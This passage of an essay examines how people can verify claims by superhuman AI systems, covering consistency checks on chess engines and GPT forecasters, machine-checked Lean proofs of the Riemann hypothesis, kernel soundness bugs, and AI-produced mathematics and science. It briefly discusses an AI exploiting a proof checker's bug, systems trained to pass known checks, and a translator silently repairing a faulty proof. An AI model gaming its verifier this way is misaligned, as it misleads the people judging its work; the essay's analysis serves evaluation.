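A vastly superhuman strategist should be easier to recognise by its results than a slightly superhuman one, which partly counters the erosion argument. But where outcomes depend mostly on luck, even perfect advice might succeed only 55% of the time.

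The calculation also rests on two favorable assumptions, that everyone agrees on what counts as success and that the 50% figure is known. If the examiner has to measure the ordinary strategist's success rate too, the test needs nearly 1,600 decisions from each adviser.

An AI adviser can be easier to test than a human one, because copies of the same system could advise a thousand shops on their prices at once and produce a thousand results within months. The results would not be fully independent, since the same recession could hit every shop, but they would be far more informative than one strategist's career. The approach would not work for wars or mergers, which are too rare and too different from one another.

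### Consistency checks

Ratings and average scores measure performance over many decisions, so an examiner cannot use them to determine whether a particular move, forecast or piece of advice is right. Fluri and colleagues devised a way to find some errors in individual decisions without knowing the right answer. The examiner asks a system several questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the examiner may not know which.

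For example, a team has to survive the group stage to win the World Cup. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can check whether the two forecasts are consistent.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They used four checks:

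- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- Exchanging the positions of White and Black should not change the rating for the player whose turn it is.
- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should leave the rating about the same.

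Leela was usually consistent. Its two ratings differed by more than 0.25, an eighth of the scale, in 0.6% of the rotated or reflected boards, 0.2% of the recommended moves, 0.05% of the forced moves and 0.01% of the exchanged positions. But some failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

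These errors become rarer as the engine gets stronger. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But the examiner can also find more failures by searching harder. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistencies worse found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were consistent. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%, rewording a question should not change the answer, and forecasts of the 100-metre world record should never get slower in later years. The last check used Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen. If a model gives B a 40% chance, and A a 50% chance if B happens,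 it implies a 20% chance of both. If it also gives A a 60% chance, and B an 80% chance if A happens, it implies a 48% chance of both, contradicting the first figure.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo: serious failures | GPT-4: serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Trend over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

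Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors after simple ones stop, since GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule. But the rates in different rows are not directly comparable. The probabilities given to a forecast and its opposite counted as a serious failure only if their total missed 100% by more than 20 percentage points, whereas the two sides of Bayes' rule had to differ by only four. Both models are also long out of date, so the figures show what the method can find but provide little evidence about the forecasters of 2026.

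Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Hardly anyone thinks an additional crime should help a suspect get bail, even though people may disagree about who deserves it.

They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether the facts of a case amount to a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision. But when they looked inside the model to find the fact it gave the most weight, and reworded that fact, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped.

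When forecasts are inconsistent, their score can sometimes be calculated before the event. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an event happening and 60% to the event not happening. Whatever the outcome, the model's squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36. Their average is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to both.

This is an upper bound on how good those two answers are, but not on what the model could do with better elicitation. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of serious failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. A developer could therefore train a system to pass the checks examiners are known to use, without making it consistent in general.

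Consistency checks can expose errors in a superhuman adviser's work, but passing them does not show that its answers are correct or that it is superhuman. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless but perfectly passes the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule. A strategist with a coherent but mistaken picture of the world would pass them too.

Fluri and colleagues also hope that such checks could catch a system lying, because they assume it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. If they are right, an inconsistency would be evidence about motives as well as ability, but the examiner would still have to work out whether the system had lied or made a mistake.

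## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code in the computer language Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came with no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

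Proofs written for people take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

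The erosion argument does not hold everywhere. Alpöge's proof was verified even though no expert had read it and hardly anyone could have followed it.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians normally leave for readers to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. The programming language mathematicians most often use for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

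In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "piece of text" in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement, which takes a lot of computing but no insight.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Lean's other tools help people and AI systems build proofs, and a mistake in those tools does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proof that results. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of RSA-896, but much longer.

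A new Lean proof can cite any theorem or definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, instead of starting from the axioms. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, and experts review what goes into it. It was the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems can now write proofs far faster than people can read them.

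Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing that an AI-generated Lean proof establishes a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them one by one for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

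Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than or equal to 3. Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, since a statement doesn't have to be true to be well-formed.

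Someone would soon notice this slip, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is a bigger risk for an examiner. Suppose somebody corrected the problem with zero but added a condition that c is smaller than a. The statement would then be true, and a schoolchild could prove it. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the statement would not be Fermat's Last Theorem.

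For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities could use a statement already in Mathlib that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints the Lean version, which fits on one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Any number theorist can compare that with a textbook. The definition of the zeta function takes more work to check, but neither Alpöge nor Claude had to supply it.

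Mathematicians could state the hypothesis in proof assistants (programs like Lean) years before anyone could prove it, as Buzzard (2021) noted at the time.

Other theorems are much harder to state. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and one theorem lists them all. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code outside Mathlib. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no general family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem is that Axiom's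 system proved it.

That evidence guards against only one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still pass the check. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out, as with a software specification, and for some theorems that is a lot of work. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

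OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 of these for which the code does not include the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code was a corollary from section 5 of the paper.

### Does the code compile?

To compile a proof, Lean turns the source code into detailed proof objects and passes them to the kernel. If a step fails, Lean reports an error.

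Hardware is the main obstacle to checking large proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the files of anyone who compiles it.

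Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error on the day of the announcement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did the same (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By the time of the communities' statement, dozens of people had reported success, and their computers had all produced the same exported proof.

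### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem named "riemannHypothesis" may not state the Riemann hypothesis. Somewhere in 17 million lines, the code could redefine a term so that the final statement looks familiar but is trivial, and nobody would find the change by reading.

The communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, where Alpöge's code could not affect it. Two independent programs compared this statement with the one the code proved, and both found them identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were exact copies of the official ones.

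The code could also have assumed what it was supposed to prove. Lean lets an author add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so an author could in principle add the Riemann hypothesis itself. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why people should check that list. It gives a very short bogus proof of Fermat's theorem that Lean displayed as correct. The list for this proof contained Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, which amounts to trusting that Lean's compiler has no bugs.

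Sutherland and Rubinstein each found that the Riemann proof used only the three standard axioms. Rubinstein also scanned all the source files for anything else that could introduce an unproved assumption.

### Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in the kernel. The kernel failed to check some parts of one complicated kind of definition, and the code exploited this to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug would have let someone "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, or its opposite. According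 to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the Lean team published a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

The usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through a second kernel written by a different programmer. This nearly failed for the Collatz code, which also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Checkers give much less protection when they share parts of their design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

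An AI system asked for a hard proof might look for a bug like this instead. The test would then measure its skill at breaking software rather than its mathematical ability, and the examiner might not notice. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people began to wonder about this in 2026, when AI systems had become very good at finding bugs. Breitner has seen no AI system do it unless someone explicitly asked it to.

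Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, according to this proof, whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory makes all of them true. No structure makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A faulty proof would now probably be accepted only if it triggered separate bugs in two unrelated sets of programming tools.

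Several checkers examined the Riemann proof within hours of its release:

| Checker | Author | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Claude, under Breitner's supervision | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |

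The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at first returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition used in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it, and the communities' statement the next day lists con-ron among the checkers that had examined the proof. All of these programs read either an exported copy of the proof or its compiled files, and the communities note that malicious code hidden in the original could not run from the exported copy.

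### What people still have to take on trust

Claude found much of the proof, wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is reliable, and helped Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks. That might worry an examiner who suspected Claude of deception, but people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, the official kernel also checked con-leche's reliability proof, and dozens of people compiled the code. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The fastest one needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions, and took under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

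The size of such proofs may become a bigger problem than dishonesty. De Moura reports proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines, and says that the current method of rechecking proofs with independent kernels does not scale that far. If only the companies that build AI systems could afford to run the checks, everyone else would have to trust their results.

Proofs can also be shortened. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including two versions of the official one, and all six accepted it in a run that took five hours.

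As with the factoring of RSA-896, none of these checks can show who contributed what. The main evidence is Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

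In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It said that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time when an external force acts on it. OpenAI published a written proof for mathematicians and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the written results. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they do not match, so Lean's check of the formal proof does not verify the written one.

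One lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function, up to some order m, using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order m + 5 for the same conclusion, which is a stronger assumption, so it does not establish the lemma. The two proofs also use different arguments to reach different bounds on the effect of the fluid's pressure, and the written proof's bound does not follow from the Lean proof's.

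Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof of a true school-level statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models to translate the proof into Lean, and it returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original proof was right. Testing only whether Lean accepts a translation rewards a system for repairing a broken argument instead of translating it faithfully.

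Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true. They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result concerns the worst case, and they were still able to compare the written proof with the Lean proof line by line, though they found the work slow and delicate.

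The Lean proof settles whether OpenAI's system can prove the theorem. Writing a correct proof for mathematicians is a separate capability, and testing it still requires mathematicians to read the written proof carefully. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it included no written proof that could differ from the formal one.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The most digested was a human-readable proof that smooth flows can break down under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Next came a similar result for the Navier-Stokes equations without any external force. The strategy of its paper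 was broadly clear, but the paper still needed work before it would count as properly written. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

All three results came with Lean proofs. Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so its output doesn't show whether mathematicians can follow the proof or learn anything from it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann result is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. Mathematicians may well want to reserve the word for that, but doing so would not weaken the evidence about what Claude and Alpöge can do. They established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody had been able to do in more than 160 years.

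De Toffoli and Duede's standard does matter for broader claims about AI. If a company says that its system can advance mathematicians' understanding, a Lean proof is poor evidence, and someone has to check whether mathematicians understand more than they did before. Sometimes they do learn from an AI's proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a month before Alpöge's announcement, and that human experts managed to understand the proof.

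The same work has begun on the full hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page explanation for the zeta function. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. The kernels have accepted a complete proof, but a reader following the argument through Rubinstein's draft still has to take those claims on trust.

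## Scientific discoveries that no machine can certify

A company that announces an AI discovery usually claims that the result is true, that it is new, and that the AI found it. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or that the AI found it. For a drug or a new material, no program can show even that the result is true.

People check whether a result is true by reading the argument, repeating the experiment or running a trial. To check that it is new, they search the literature and ask specialists. A single earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, but no search can prove that such a paper doesn't exist. An upper bound on a capability is hard to establish for much the same reason. To check that the AI found the result, they need to know what the system had read, what instructions it received and what people did with its drafts.

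Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI system made a discovery itself. Mossel (2026) points out in *The Refutability Gap* that companies train their models on data nobody else can search, and that a "discovery" might already be in that data, worded differently or in another language. Companies also seldom publish transcripts or failed attempts, and they update their models so often that even the original team may not be able to repeat a result. Mossel concludes that claims of AI discovery are not yet scientific, because nobody could refute them, and asks developers to publish the training code, the training data, the model and every prompt.

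That standard would rule out every discovery by a closed model. It also matters much more for novelty and credit than for truth, since anyone can refute a false theorem without knowing what its author had read.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that this much computing costs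 very roughly $100 to $1,000.

In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal". Other people could check the result quickly because it came with a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, it warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Within a day it withdrew three of them because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs,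 which they consider normal for research mathematics.

According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, OpenAI said that 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42%, had a formal proof of their main result. Buzzard's figures are lower. If about 38 of the 290 Lean files leave out the paper's main theorem, only about 250 papers, or 35%, have a main theorem that a machine could certify. In November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that for many of these, nobody had yet gone through the four questions that establish what a Lean file proves, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any to fail.

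The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Papers by people may well have a higher error rate. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent mathematics papers. The model flagged errors in about 6% of them serious enough to require reworking a central claim. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers and confirmed mistakes in five, one of them Castillo-Ramirez's own. But the 2.4% comes from a few days of reading, so it is a lower bound on the share of manuscripts with errors.

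The 4,000 attempts are another reason for caution. Suppose the model solved 300 of the problems and failed on 3,700, and OpenAI's screening caught 99% of the failures. The 37 failures it missed would make up 11% of the released results. A company that tries more hard problems therefore needs better screening.

Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another, as the sign error did. One of the most ambitious manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm could tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee could accept every step of the proof and still not know whether the theorem was true.

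### What checking costs

Mathematicians expected the checking to be slow. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that going through the proofs would take months and that their quality seemed to vary wildly. According to Signal Desk, Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who, as a journal editor, would have put one paper "straight into the bin". She adds that referees can take years to review long technical papers.

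By a rough estimate, checking the results would take far more time than producing them. At three hours each, 372 results add up to about 47 days of ChatGPT Pro computing, although a few, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, probably took far more. If an expert could check each of the 419 manuscripts that lack a formal proof in one month, checking them all would take about 35 years of expert time.

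An examiner who only wants to know how reliable the model is could check far fewer results. Suppose experts checked 60 of the 419, chosen at random, and found no serious errors. We could then be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 419 were wrong. The checking would take five years of expert time, or five months for a dozen people. The estimate would be of little use to a mathematician who needed one particular theorem, and it assumes that the experts would recognise an error.

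Unlike a mistake in a bridge design, a mistake in these papers is also unlikely to be discovered through use. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical application for any of the results.

Formal proof may shorten the queue of manuscripts waiting for referees. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. It was not formally verified until November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Until that summer, AI systems made many mistakes when translating ordinary proofs into Lean. By November, Anthropic said it could repeat its 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If that progress continues, most of OpenAI's 419 manuscripts could be formally verified before anyone has time to referee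 them.

### Correct results that were not new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős had scattered these problems through published papers and letters to mathematicians around the world, according to Quanta Magazine. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists them, quickly called the announcement a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems.

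Checking the mathematics would not have exposed this mistake, because the solutions were correct. GPT-5 had found papers that the list's maintainer had missed, which was still evidence of a capability, though not the one Weil had announced.

Later claims about Erdős problems held up better. Storyboard18 reported in early 2026 that mathematicians credited AI systems with autonomous progress on some of the problems and with finding earlier research on others. In May, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the disproof impressed Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to find one. An overlooked solution in earlier research is less likely when specialists have tried a problem and failed.

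OpenAI was criticized over novelty again in August 2026, this time for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company originally wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Experts who spent the next few days reading the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Checking the proofs in Lean could not have revealed this, because a formal proof records the theorems it uses but not the papers its ideas came from.

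A theorem can be new even if the ideas in its proof are not. OpenAI's October solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick that Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who sent reactions to Proofs and Prompts, recognised from two recent papers. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

It is harder to say exactly how the AI found the October results. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them, and did not list all the problems it had tried. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that nobody can tell from this whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. This objection is fair against broad claims about the model, but weaker against the narrow claim that it can solve research problems, since people could hardly have written hundreds of such papers in secret.

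### The A-Lab's new materials

Laboratory results raise the same three questions, but the evidence is noisier. At the A-Lab, in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix and heat powders while software chooses the recipes and interprets the measurements. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

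The A-Lab identified its products with X-rays. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and the software compared each pattern with the one the intended compound should produce. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began to object publicly within days. In March 2024, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They had examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

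Some of the software's fits to the X-ray patterns were poor. The predictions also ignored disorder by giving each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two similar metals often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have very similar X-ray patterns, and chemists often already know the disordered one. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

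Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critique did not undermine all of that demonstration, since the robots had prepared and measured samples around the clock.

The A-Lab's software marked its own answers as correct, and it took experts to see that they were wrong. These checkers had more knowledge than the system, which is the reverse of the situation in the erosion argument.

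In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, far too many to test in a laboratory. Mossel cites later work by specialists who found that many were unstable or only trivially different from known compounds.

### A hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist

An examiner can test a system's scientific judgment by asking it a question whose answer the examiner has found but not published. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London did this with Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025) describes the test.

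The team studies stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside protein shells. To get into a new cell, a shell needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team wanted to know how the same stretches of DNA had reached so many different species. After years of experiments, they had concluded that the shells can take tails from many kinds of phage, and that each kind of tail fits different bacteria. The AI co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked this one first. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to the team's computer, and Google said it did not.

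The test resembles the one in which an examiner secretly multiplies two primes, but here the answer was less secret. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been able to read a 2023 paper by the same team about how such DNA steals phage tails. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published "in different bits" and that the system had put them together.

Experiments had confirmed the hypothesis before the system proposed it, so the disagreement is about how large a step the system took, not whether the hypothesis was right. A cautious reading is that the system can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis that specialists had not yet published. This is a useful lower bound on its ability, but it is based on one question and does not extend to ideas for which the literature contains no clues.

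In February 2026 eleven mathematicians issued the First Proof challenge, a set of ten research problems from their own work that had never appeared online. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed an internal model had probably solved six, then withdrew one. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Knowing the answer helps less when it is a long proof, because a different proof may also be correct.

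### Trials and line-by-line audits

Drug trials can test an AI system's idea without anyone understanding how the system reached it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues report a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

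The doctors could measure this without knowing why the AI had picked that protein. But the trial mainly tested safety, and each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit. A trial like this compares the drug with a placebo, so it cannot show whether the AI chose better than a good team of chemists would have.

An examiner can check the claims in a research report one at a time. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues describe a system that reads papers and analyses data for hours before writing a report. They asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three of its reports.

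| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation did worst, and it is also the hardest kind to judge. A scientist can rerun an analysis or look up a citation, but whether the findings support a conclusion is a matter of expert opinion. (The sample of 19 is small, so the true figure could easily be 40% or 75%.)

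If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being accurate, all five will be accurate only about a third of the time. A reader who wants to rely on the conclusion has to check all five, which uses up some of the time the system saved.

### Had the AI outgrown its checkers?

Most of the failures in these cases have ordinary explanations.

| Claim | What went wrong | How people found out | Time taken |
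|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | A sign error sank three, and others needed repairs | Review after release | One day for the withdrawals; most of the rest still unchecked |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | The solutions were already in print | Bloom knew what "open" meant on the list | Days at most |
| OpenAI's ten results | Two used recent ideas without proper credit | Specialists read the paper | Days |
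| The A-Lab's 41 compounds | Software misread X-ray data | Chemists redid the analysis | Days for the first objections, about three months for the full critique |
| The AI co-scientist's hypothesis | It was right, but less of a leap than it seemed | A reporter compared it with the team's earlier paper | Weeks |

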